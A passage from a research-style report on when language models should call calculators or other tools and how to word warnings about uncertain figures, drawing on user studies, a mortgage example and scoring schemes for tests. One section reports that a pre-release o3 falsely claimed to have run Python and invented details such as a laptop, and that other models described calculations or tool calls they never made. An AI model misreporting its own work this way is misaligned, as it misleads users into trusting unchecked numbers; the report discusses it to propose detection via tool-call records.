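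The probe also worked better than the model's stated confidence. With Qwen3-4B, the probe gave 84.8% accuracy at 0.46 tool calls per task, compared with 82.4% at 0.52 for a trigger based on stated confidence. So many of the stated ratings were tied that three different cut-offs produced the same result.

The probe may partly detect difficult questions rather than the model's own limits. The researchers tested this by training another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. With a similar number of tool calls, it reached 82.2% accuracy, not far below the first probe's 84.8%. In a financial assistant, a plain rule such as "use the calculator for anything with more than two digits" might therefore provide much of the benefit.

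### Is a saved call worth the lost accuracy?

The probe method lost 3.6 percentage points of accuracy for each call per task that it saved, or 0.036 right answers per saved call. If a wrong answer costs £24.23, as in the loan example, then by the tool-call rule, saving a call is worthwhile only if the call costs more than about 87p. With the instruction to use tools sparingly, the threshold is about £4.46. A paid research service might charge that much for a call, but calculator calls are cheaper.

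The results of Wu and colleagues support the same conclusion. When GPT-OSS-120B decided for itself when to use a calculator, it called it on 61% of the products and got every product right. Using a probe to decide cut calls to 4% but lowered accuracy to 91%, which is not worthwhile unless calls need to be limited. The probe was useful when they were. When Qwen3-30B-A3B could use the calculator on only 40% of the products, giving those calls to the problems that the probe rated as most in need raised accuracy from 66% to 82%.

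The same researchers found utility much harder to predict than need. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on the quality of the tool's reply and on whether the model can use it well. These extra factors matter little when a strong model uses a calculator, since nearly every needed call helps, but they matter more for search, which may return an out-of-date rate or one for another country.

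### Training a model to make the decision

The simplest training method is to show a model examples of good decisions. Sun, Liu and colleagues built examples from each model's own results, with a direct answer where the model had succeeded alone and a tool call where it had failed. Training on 900 of these examples raised accuracy by two or three points in three models but reduced tool calls in only one. With 6,000 examples, Qwen3-4B made slightly more calls than before. The researchers note that a different training objective might work better.

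In *Alignment for Efficient Tool Calling of Large Language Models*, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained models to call a tool only when their confidence was low. According to Sun, Liu and colleagues, this cut calls by about half on arithmetic and factual questions. But the tools in that study returned the correct answer, so a model could not fail by sending the wrong formula, as it can with a real tool.

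Reinforcement learning can charge the model for each call, and *OTC* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, uses it to train models to make fewer of them. In its simplest form, such a reward could be:

reward = correctness − k × number of calls

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A single call raises the expected reward when t − p is greater than k, so setting k = c/L reproduces the tool-call rule. For the loan, where a call costs 1p and the loss is £24.23, k should be about 0.0004.

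A trainer who cares mainly about fees might choose a much larger k. At 0.5, the model would learn to skip the calculator for the loan, because the calculator improves its chances by only 0.38. That would save a penny at an expected cost of £9.21. A fixed k also sets the same penalty for a pub quiz question and a mortgage calculation, although L is very different. A trainer could set k by the type of question, or remove the penalty for cheap tools such as calculators and keep it for expensive ones.

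The model still needs to be trained to state its confidence. After deciding whether to use a tool, it must estimate t, the chance that the result is right, to decide whether to warn the user. If an error is nine times as harmful as a needless warning, a result with a 98% chance of being right needs no warning.

### When a number from a tool still needs a warning

A calculator removes slips in arithmetic but not errors in what the model types, such as a 30-year term for a 25-year loan.

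Some of these errors come from ambiguity. Dividing the 5% by twelve assumes that the lender quotes a nominal annual rate. If 5% is the effective rate, which already includes compounding within the year, the payment is £1,387.53 instead of £1,403.02. Each figure is correct under its own assumption. A useful note would be: "I used a calculator and treated 5% as a nominal annual rate, divided by 12. It's worth checking with your lender that it quotes the rate this way." The borrower can then check the assumption, which may be wrong, without redoing the arithmetic.

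A model can also use code in place of reasoning, a failure that Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) call tool-induced myopia in *From Proof to Program*. They gave seven models 1,000 competition maths problems for which Python is helpful but not enough. A model may, for example, test many cases with a program and present the pattern as a general truth without showing why it must hold.

With Python, average accuracy rose from 38% to 43%, and o4-mini's rose from 45% to 64%. But when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the reasoning in pairs of solutions, it chose the ones written without Python 52% of the time on average. That margin is small, GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, and for two models it chose the Python solutions more often. The change in the type of error is more informative. Models with Python made fewer arithmetic mistakes but more mistakes of logic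 and more unsupported assumptions. The researchers also read 70 correct answers that their measures had marked as high-risk, and found this failure of reasoning in 54% of them.

Calculating a few cases doesn't show that a claim is always true. Asked "Is it always better to overpay my mortgage than to save?", a model might run the numbers for three savings rates, find that overpaying is better each time and answer "always". It should list the rates it tried and warn that a higher one could reverse the result. This hardly matters for the loan payment, where the code only evaluates a known formula.

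The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. Telling it to treat code results "only as helpful hints" improved its reasoning but lowered its accuracy from 27.0% to 25.1%. They also trained it on pairs of solutions with the same results, one with proper reasoning and one that relied on the code. GPT-5 chose the trained model's solutions over those of the original model with Python 58% of the time, and accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%.

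### Claims to have run code

A warning based on tool use fails if the model's output falsely reports using a tool. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often produced false claims that it had run Python code, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned these claims, the model made up details to support them, such as the laptop on which it had supposedly run the code.

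By contrast, the public versions of o3 and o4-mini could use Python while they reasoned, according to OpenAI's system card. OpenAI has since retired both models, so the report can't show how often current models claim calculations they never ran. Other models have made similar claims. Anthropic saw Claude claim to have done a calculation of which researchers could find no trace, and the Llama models in When2Tool described tool calls they never made.

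Falsely claiming to have run code does more harm than not saying how a number was produced. A borrower who reads "I ran this in Python" has a good reason to skip checking the number, even when the model made up the claim and only guessed the number.

Developers can deal with this without relying on the model's honesty, because a real tool call leaves a record. The software can add a label such as "worked out with a calculator" only when the record contains a call, and can flag any reply that claims a calculation when there was no call. It should also compare the figure in the reply with the one the tool returned. Without that check, a reply that gives £1,430.02 when the tool returned 1403.016 would still carry the label, despite the copying error.

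### A spreadsheet function that shouldn't do sums

Microsoft Excel's COPILOT function sends an instruction and a range of cells to a language model and puts the reply in the sheet. When Microsoft introduced the function in August 2025, the company told users not to rely on it for numerical calculations and recommended Excel's own formulas, such as SUM, for any task that needs accuracy or has to give the same result each time.

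The tool-call rule also favors Excel's own formulas over a language model for adding up a column. The formulas are exact, free and already in the program, so a user gains nothing by having the model do it. An error in a spreadsheet can also spread, because other cells may use the result. If the model gives a different answer when the sheet recalculates, a total can change even though its inputs did not.

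The guidance is more useful than a general notice that AI can make mistakes, because it names the kind of task to avoid and offers an alternative. But users have to find it on a help page. A warning beside the cell would reach more people, and software could trigger it whenever someone asks COPILOT for a sum or an average. Better still, the model could write the formula and let Excel evaluate it. The user could click the cell and see `=SUM(B2:B40)`, which is much easier to check than a bare total.

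### Do consequential fields need a different kind of model?

In *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (September 2026) argue that adding tools to a language model is the wrong approach for fields such as insurance, banking and medicine. They propose "large quantitative models" trained on a field's numerical records. These models would trace every output to the records behind it, give ranges with guaranteed coverage and decline to answer when there is too little evidence. A language model would only interpret the user's question and describe the result.

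Their main argument concerns lost information. Suppose an insurer sums up a table of claims as "claims rose sharply last year", and a user asks for the exact rise. If the sentence leaves 64 equally likely answers, no model that sees only the sentence can be right more than one time in 64, however large it is. They express the general point as a lower limit on the chance of error:

chance of error ≥ (η − 1) / log₂(m − 1)

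Here m is the number of possible answers, and η is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains after reading the description. If m is 1,025 and 64 answers remain equally likely, η is 6 and the limit is 5/10, or 50%. The true figure in this example is 98%, so the limit is loose, but it doesn't depend on the model.

The mathematics is sound, but it applies only when the model lacks the data, and the loan question contains every input. If a table is too big for a prompt, the model can write a program to read it. Vandeventer and colleagues reply that tools improve a model's access to the record without changing the data it learned from. That is true, but access is enough for a user who needs one correct total.

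Their point about reproducibility is stronger. A calculator gives the same result for the same expression, but a language model may write a different expression next time. Claude Opus 4.8 similarly analyzed the same data three times and found very different effects. A bank that has to justify a capital reserve to a regulator can't accept such variation, and a fixed, inspectable model would help.

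There is little evidence that the proposed models would do better. The main example is a system for detecting intruders on a computer network, in which a separate model makes the decisions and a language model writes the explanations. On held-out attacks, 91% of its alerts were correct and it caught 87% of the events. But the authors compared it with other specialised detectors, not with a language model that could use the same tools. They also accept that the system does not fully meet their own definition. All three are affiliated with a company, Duo Dimensio, and have worked on such models, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

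GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on research calculations in physics is also evidence that language models can handle serious quantitative work. Unlike those calculations, analyzing an insurance portfolio is not a self-contained problem, so the case for dedicated models is strongest where the records are huge, private and open to audit. For everyday questions about loans and taxes, a language model with a calculator and a clear statement of its inputs is enough. As in the proposal, the model could also link each figure to its source and omit any figure whose source is missing.

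### What to say when there is no tool

If a model has no calculator, or its call to one fails, it should say so and not quietly substitute its own estimate. The user can't otherwise tell an estimate from a calculated figure.

The model can also make the check easy by doing the part it is good at. It usually knows the formula even when it can't evaluate it reliably, so it can write the formula in a form that the user can paste into a spreadsheet. For the loan, the reply could read:

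"I don't have a calculator here, so I can only estimate the payment at about £1,400 a month. For the exact figure, you can paste `=PMT(0.05/12, 300, -240000)` into a spreadsheet. This assumes a 5% nominal annual rate, 25 years and no fees."

The spreadsheet returns £1,403.02. The reply rounds the estimate because the model has no basis for the pence, and it lists the assumptions because a false one would make the formula just as wrong as the estimate. This is slightly longer than "please verify this figure", but it lets the user check the figure in a few seconds.

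When a model recalls a figure, such as a tax threshold, a spreadsheet can't check it, so the model should give the figure's year and name the official page where the user can check it.

When an error could cause serious harm, as with a drug dose, giving even a rough figure may be a mistake, because someone in a hurry may use it anyway. The model should leave the number out, explain which inputs the calculation needs, and send the user to a pharmacist or an approved dosing calculator.

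## Which warnings make people check the number?

People accept fewer wrong answers when a reply expresses doubt about that particular answer or links to sources they can check. In one experiment, opening half of a system's replies with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" raised the share of questions people got right from 64% to 73%. General notices that AI can make mistakes have weaker and less consistent effects. None of the experiments behind these findings used a loan payment or a tax bill, and only one asked people to estimate a number.

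### Notices that never change

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a standard disclaimer on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three written cases and then read advice, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for a different diagnosis. Some students also saw the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the notice changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who did not.

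This is weaker evidence against disclaimers than the title suggests. The students gave the advice only about half the weight that people usually give advice in such experiments, so the notice could not have made them much more cautious. A borrower who would accept any figure might react differently. The estimate is also imprecise, since the data are consistent with anything from half the odds of changing a diagnosis to two and a half times the odds. Because the researchers made every case ambiguous, the trial can't show whether the notice helps people reject wrong advice.

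In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short passages about finance, medicine and AI. The passages had no disclaimer, or had one in small type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. Participants rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them from 1 to 5. The average was 3.40 for the bold version and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, a difference that could be due to chance. The 3.12 is a rating of a disclaimer that participants never saw, so these ratings are not a useful measurement. Todkar also suggests that people overlook banners, but the evidence is a rating of 3.11 with a banner against 3.12 without a disclaimer.

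One participant in that study wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits, which increased their confidence in the information. If many people react this way, a disclaimer could make a wrong number more convincing, so this effect deserves a proper test.

In their review, Blanchard and colleagues also found that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. They think telling people where a system tends to fail is more promising, and cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A financial assistant, for example, might say "I often get compound interest wrong without a calculator" instead of "I can make mistakes".

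### Three interventions tested on estimates

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) ran the experiment that comes closest to testing numerical advice. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate, one holding 403 chickpeas and the other 856 jellybeans. Participants answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. They earned a bonus for a right answer or an estimate within 10% of the true count.

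The researchers deliberately mixed good and bad advice. One group saw it unaltered, and the other three saw one of these versions:

- **Disclaimer:** a fixed sentence at the end asked the reader to verify the information.
- **Highlighting:** red and pink marked the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- **Hidden answer:** the advice gave the reasoning or the steps of the calculation but left out the final answer.

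For the jars, the researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In the table, a person followed the advice if they moved more than halfway from their own guess towards it. Someone who guesses 400, reads advice of 800 and changes to 700 has moved 75% of the way. For the jars, good advice means advice closer to the truth than the person's own guess. The figures leave out cases where the person already agreed with the advice.

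| Version | Reasoning: followed right advice | Reasoning: followed wrong advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 66% | 56% | 80% | 61% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 74% | 53% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 80% | 58% |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 45% | 45% |

On the jars, no version reliably improved appropriate reliance. This was true whether following the advice meant moving towards it at all, moving more than halfway to it, or adopting it almost completely. The disclaimer seems to have made people slightly more cautious about both good and bad advice. Across all groups, the average error was 45.7% before the advice and 47.0% after it. It would have been 29.0% if people had always chosen the more accurate of their own guess and the advice.

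A likely reason is that participants couldn't check the advice by counting the beans, so a warning could only make them trust the number less. The jar results therefore apply better to figures that users can't readily check, such as the cost of a future roof repair, than to a loan payment, which a borrower can check in a minute.

On the reasoning questions, the disclaimer improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04). However, Bo and colleagues tested three interventions without correcting for multiple comparisons. If none of them worked, there would still be about a 14% chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold, so this result needs repeating.

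Hiding the answer had a clearer effect in the jar task, but not a useful one, because it made people less likely to move towards good advice as well as bad. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards bad advice fell from 85% to 57%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took for their first guess. If a model gives a borrower only a formula and leaves the last step to them, the borrower may likewise disregard its advice. It is safer to give both the figure and a way to check it.

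### Doubt about one particular answer

A warning can also be part of the answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight. One of these groups saw no expressions of doubt. For the other two, half of the answers, chosen at random, opened with doubt, phrased in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and impersonally for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). The fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web.

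People who saw first-person doubt got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no doubt. Those who saw impersonal doubt got 67.9%, which is not clearly different from the score of those who saw none. People without AI got 74.2%. They searched the web for 93% of the questions, while people who saw the AI's answers without doubt searched for 19%.

The next table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

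| Phrasing | Right answer, no doubt | Right answer, doubt | Wrong answer, no doubt | Wrong answer, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92% | 89% | 56% | 48% |
| Impersonal | 95% | 83% | 67% | 52% |

These figures complicate the case for first-person wording. On wrong answers, impersonal doubt reduced agreement by 15 percentage points and first-person doubt by only 8. The first-person group did better overall partly because they agreed with 56% of the wrong answers that expressed no doubt, compared with 67% in the group that never saw any doubt.

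Frequent first-person doubt may make people wary of the whole system. Participants who saw such doubt also reported less desire to use the system (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25). Their caution was useful here because the system was wrong half the time, but users of a good assistant need to doubt the marked figure and trust the rest. The researchers had not planned to split the results by right and wrong answers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

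Expressions of doubt prompted some people to check. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search on 34% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23% of those that didn't. But when Kim and colleagues asked why the system expressed uncertainty, only five of 186 people took it as encouragement to check. Most thought the system couldn't answer the question, and a few suspected it was trying to avoid blame. A warning should therefore tell the user what to do.

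The doubt appeared at random, so it fell on right answers as often as wrong ones. If it had appeared only on wrong answers and people had reacted the same way, accuracy would have been, going by the table, about three points higher in the first-person group and seven in the impersonal group. These gains are a rough estimate of what better calibration could add.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

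Language models usually explain their answers, and many now add links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested explanations and links with 308 people, giving each person eight hard factual questions. The AI was right half the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
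| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more often with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good warning should.

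If most participants gained this benefit at all, they did so without opening a link, since 189 of the 308 never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but didn't click. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links in the study were real and mostly accurate. An invented link could do harm, since some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

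Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. According to one reply, more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but the populations it gave were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share just under half. People agreed with the wrong answer 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The questions differed too, so the contradictions may not explain the whole gap.

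The Brazil example suggests that showing the inputs is a simple safeguard for calculations. If a model has used a 30-year term for a 25-year loan, a borrower who reads "£1,288.37 a month over 30 years" can spot the mistake without doing any arithmetic. Showing the inputs won't expose a compounding error, because the inputs would still be correct.

### Marking doubtful words and steps

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether a warning is more useful when it shows where the problem is. In the study, 192 people, mostly graduates, answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. Four groups of 48 saw the same replies with different signs of uncertainty. One group saw none. Another saw a bar showing a single percentage for the whole reply. A third saw a diagram that split the reply into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments,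 each with its own percentage. The last saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities.

| Display | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One percentage | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

No display improved accuracy. Shading some words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, and the increase was similar for right and wrong answers. The researchers suggest that the shading reassured people. If a few words are red, the rest of the reply may look as though it has been checked.

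The diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. With the diagram, people clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have used the diagram in place of outside evidence. One participant in this group said the AI had already summarised all the key information.

These results don't prove that detail itself is harmful, because the displays also looked different and used different methods to produce their percentages. Villavicencio and colleagues left those percentages uncorrected, and a model's stated confidence is often too high. Some participants noticed that the certainty shown did not match the quality of the answer. Accurate percentages might work better.

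The results for highlighting also conflict. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, highlighting reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice on reasoning questions from 56% to 38%, though it may also have reduced how often they followed correct advice. Participants had committed to an answer before they saw the highlighting, which may have made them more inclined to find fault with the advice.

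Shading the digits of a loan payment by token probability would be hard to interpret, because a low probability doesn't always mean that the figure is wrong. A written warning about the compounding avoids that confusion.

### What people understand by "very likely"

People and models can attach different probabilities to the same words. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used earlier psychological studies to compile the probabilities that people associate with 115 phrases. They then had GPT-4o use such phrases while answering science questions, and calculated which probability for each phrase best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

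| Phrase | What people understand | Best fit to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Confident" | 90% | 84% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "Likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

The last column shows only how GPT-4o's use of each phrase related to right answers, not what GPT-4o means by the phrase. Some of the figures also can't be taken literally. It is hard to believe that every answer GPT-4o called "likely" was wrong, and "very likely" has exactly the same value as two other phrases, which suggests the researchers had too few examples to separate them.

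When Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4o's phrases their ordinary human meanings on school maths, the AUROC was 0.41, so a reader who trusted the answers with the strongest wording would have done slightly worse than one who picked answers at random. Fitting the probabilities to the model raised the AUROC to about 0.6. GPT-4o is an old model, but a developer should run the same check on a new one before letting it choose its own words.

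The remedy is to start from a tested probability and choose a phrase that people take to mean that probability, as the training table by Eikema and colleagues does for "very likely". Readers also interpret the same phrase differently, which the averages don't show. If the exact level matters, the reply can give both the words and the number, as in "very likely, about 85%".

### A percentage, a range or a reason?

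No experiment here compares a percentage, a range and a reason as warnings about the same number, so the best choice can only be inferred from separate results.

Evidence on percentages is mixed. In the granularity experiment, seeing a single percentage made people less confident in their own answers but didn't clearly change how often they agreed with the AI. Kim and colleagues cite research in which people, including experts, often misread numerical probabilities and preferred words. But they also cite an experiment in which showing an AI's numerical confidence improved people's performance.

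The closest evidence on ranges is a study of house valuations, described by Kim and colleagues, in which a plot of the possible prices made people slow down and think more analytically. This fits estimates such as repair costs, where the true figure could fall anywhere in a range, better than it fits the loan payment, which has one right answer that a calculator can find.

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for giving a reason with a warning. It presents a tool that picks out doubtful passages in a long reply, ranks them, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do next. Eighteen people used both this tool and a simpler one that showed only signs of confidence. They checked more efficiently with the first tool and found the work less demanding. But checking was already their task, so the study doesn't show that a reason would make an ordinary user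 start to check.

In interviews with 12 daily users before building the tool, Mei and colleagues also found that very specific details often made people suspicious. This suggests that a figure given to the penny doesn't always look more trustworthy. But these readers were looking for doubtful passages, and a borrower in a hurry may not be.

### Do warnings make people reject right answers?

Warnings make some people reject right answers, and the decision to warn has to account for this. The simple rule at the start of the report, to warn when p is below L/(L + c), assumes that a warning on a wrong number prevents all the harm, but in practice a warning prevents only some of it.

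Let a be the fall in acceptance of wrong answers when they carry a warning, and b the fall in acceptance of right ones. L is the harm from accepting a wrong answer, c is now the harm from rejecting a right one, and p is the chance that the answer is right. A warning does more good than harm when (1 − p) × a × L is greater than p × b × c, which is when:

p < aL / (aL + bc)

In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, a was 8.4 percentage points and b was 3.0 for first-person doubt. For impersonal doubt, a was 15.2 and b was 11.7.

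| Phrasing | Warn below this p if both mistakes are equally harmful | Warn below this p if accepting a wrong answer is nine times as harmful |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 74% | 96% |
| Impersonal | 57% | 92% |

These cut-offs are only illustrations, since the differences they are based on are uncertain and come from medical questions. But they show that a warning can be worthwhile even if it leads some people to reject correct answers.

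The harm from rejecting a right answer also depends on what the person does next. In a yes-or-no experiment, someone who rejects a right answer gives a wrong one. A borrower who doubts the correct £1,403.02 can enter the loan into a calculator and get £1,403.02 again, so the needless warning wastes only a minute. The objection is much stronger for numbers that the user can't easily check. For example, a patient who doubts a correct dose might skip the medicine.

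### Do people stop noticing warnings?

People may learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, which is known as alarm fatigue. These experiments were too short to show how quickly this happens with language models. Participants in the jar experiment typically finished in under ten minutes, and those in the 2024 medical experiment in about 20. Bo and colleagues caution that the benefit of their disclaimer may not last, and suggest varying the warnings or showing them only when errors are especially common.

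A warning is more likely to keep people's attention if checking often reveals an error. Suppose an assistant gives 100 numbers, of which five are wrong. If every number carries a warning, a user who checks them all will find an error in one check out of 20. If only ten numbers carry a warning, and four of those are wrong, the user will find an error in four checks out of ten but will get no warning about the fifth wrong number.

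That level of selectivity is hard to reach when errors are rare, because even an accurate alarm, like the one for addition, will then be wrong most of the times it goes off. A developer can keep most false alarms from users by having each alarm trigger a calculator first. The user then needs a warning only if no calculator is available or doubt remains about the inputs.

### The loan warning, rewritten

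A version of the loan warning that takes account of these experiments could read:

"I'm not sure of this figure because I worked out 25 years of compounding without a calculator. I estimate about £1,400 a month for £240,000 at 5% over 25 years. I'd check it with this repayment calculator before you budget for it."

The last three words would link to a calculator the developer has tested. The table shows how much support each choice has.

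| Choice | Basis | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Express doubt about this answer, not all answers | Evidence | People agreed less with wrong answers that carried doubt, though Kim and colleagues did not plan that analysis |
| Use "I'm not sure" | Evidence, with a reservation | First-person doubt improved accuracy overall, but impersonal doubt had a larger effect on the marked answers |
| Include a link for checking | Indirect evidence | Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced agreement with wrong answers; they did not test calculators |
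| Give the figure as well as the check | Indirect evidence | Bo and colleagues found that people used good advice less when it left out the final answer |
| Give the reason for the doubt | Mostly judgement | The small study by Mei and colleagues combined reasons with other help |
| Write a sentence, with no shaded digits | Mostly judgement | Villavicencio and colleagues found more agreement with shaded words, but Bo and colleagues found less reliance on wrong advice |
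| Put the doubt before the figure | Judgement | The 2024 experiment placed it first but did not test other positions |
| List the amount, rate and term | Judgement | Readers can compare them with what they asked for |
| Round to £1,400 | Judgement | The model has no basis for the pence |
| Leave out a percentage | Judgement | A borrower who can check the payment doesn't need to know its exact probability |

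The wording should depend on where the number came from. For the payment after a fixed rate ends, the model could replace the calculator link with a range and the interest rates used to calculate it: "If rates are between 4% and 7% by then, expect to pay roughly £1,300 to £1,640 a month."

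## How can one test that a model warns when it should?

A good test has to penalise needless warnings as well as missing ones, because a model that warns about every number would catch every error. It also has to vary the figures, the wording and the tools to show whether the warnings depend on the model's own errors or only on the question's topic. Of two related published tests, one measures guessing about facts and the other measures general compliance with a developer's rules, but neither measures warnings about calculations.

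### What developers ask of their models

A tester can start from the developer's own rules. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gave detailed ones:

- The model should express uncertainty when this would, or should, affect what the user does. The less sure it is, and the more an error would cost, the more this matters.
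- If it is unsure of a number, it should round it and use a word such as "about", or give a range. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, "over 100" and "100-150" are acceptable and "127" is a violation.
- It should not give percentages or confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them.
- If it lacks confidence in an answer, it should use a tool, hedge, or explain that it can't answer confidently.

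OpenAI also ranked the possible outcomes, from best to worst, as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This order is debatable for the loan. A payment of £1,378.79 with a note about the compounding is a hedged wrong answer, so it ranks below no answer, even though it gives the borrower a figure within 2% of the truth and a way to correct it.

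OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. In August 2026 it added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). In October it reorganised the whole text around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One of these is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style guidance. Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the new one similar in philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Individual rules about numbers may still have changed, so a tester should take them from the current version.

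Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets the more general standard that Claude should be calibrated and open about how confident it is. Neither company sets a pass mark, such as the share of wrong numbers that must carry a warning. Both standards are aims that the models may not meet. OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

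### Turning the ranking into a score

To average results over many answers, a tester has to assign points to each place in OpenAI's ranking. The points below are invented, but they keep its order.

| Outcome | Points |
|---|---|
| Right, no warning | 1 |
| Right, with a warning | 0.9 |
| No answer | 0 |
| Wrong, with a warning | −0.3 |
| Wrong, no warning | −1.2 |

A silent error loses 0.9 points more than an error with a warning, and a needless warning loses 0.1 points. The model should therefore warn when p, the chance that its number is right, is below 90%, by the rule L/(L + c) from the start of the report. Declining to answer scores better than a warning when 0.9p − 0.3(1 − p) is negative, that is, when p is below 25%.

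Now suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and warns on 150 of them.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| No warning | 20 | 830 | 850 |

The model attaches a warning to 80% of its wrong answers, and 53% of the answers with warnings are wrong. Of the answers without a warning, 2.4% are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers, so a user who relies only on answers without a warning faces about a quarter of the usual risk of error.

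The next table compares this model with others that give the same 1,000 answers but warn differently.

| Policy | Errors caught | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Warn on exactly the wrong answers | 100% | 870 |
| The model above | 80% | 845 |
| Warn on every answer | 100% | 780 |
| Never warn | 0% | 780 |

A model that always warns would look perfect if it were judged only by the errors it catches. With these points, it scores exactly the same as a model that never warns, because 90% of the answers are right and 90% is also the cut-off for warning.

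A tester can make the result easier to read by reporting it as a share of the possible improvement over the better of the two fixed policies. That policy scores 780 and perfect warnings score 870, so the model above achieves (845 − 780)/(870 − 780), or 72%. A model that puts a disclaimer under every answer cannot score above zero on this scale.

### Why better models are harder to test

When a model makes fewer errors but detects them equally well, a larger share of its warnings are false alarms. The model above warns on 80% of its wrong answers and 7.8% of its right ones. This table keeps those rates fixed and changes only how many of the 1,000 answers are wrong.

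| Wrong answers | Deserved warnings | Needless warnings | Share of warnings deserved | Share of unmarked answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 39 | 91% | 18% |
| 100 | 80 | 70 | 53% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 8 | 77 | 9% | 0.2% |

With only ten wrong answers, the warnings lower the score from 978 points to 977.5. To keep 53% of its warnings justified, the model would have to cut the needless ones from 77 to 7 and still catch eight of the ten errors.

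When an error would be very harmful, it can be acceptable for most warnings to be needless. If an error without a warning were 99 times as harmful as a needless warning, a 1% chance of error would be enough to justify a warning. A developer could therefore accept many more false alarms about drug doses than about pub quiz answers.

The two rates may change as models improve. A new model may stop making the errors that were easiest to detect but still make the ones it can't recognise, or its warnings may improve along with its answers. Developers therefore need to measure both rates again for each model.

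Rare errors also make the catch rate hard to measure. If a model catches eight errors out of ten, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71–87%. A model that is wrong 1% of the time would need 10,000 questions to produce 100 errors, so most testers will use harder questions. But the share of warnings that are deserved can be much higher on those questions than in everyday use, so testers should not report it as the everyday figure. In the table, the same detector's share is 91% when half the answers are wrong and 9% when one in a hundred is.

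### Choosing the questions

The tester first needs to know which numbers the model can get right by itself. One way to find out is to ask each question many times without tools and require an answer each time. If the model gets a loan payment right in 12 of 20 runs, its chance of getting that payment right is around 60%.

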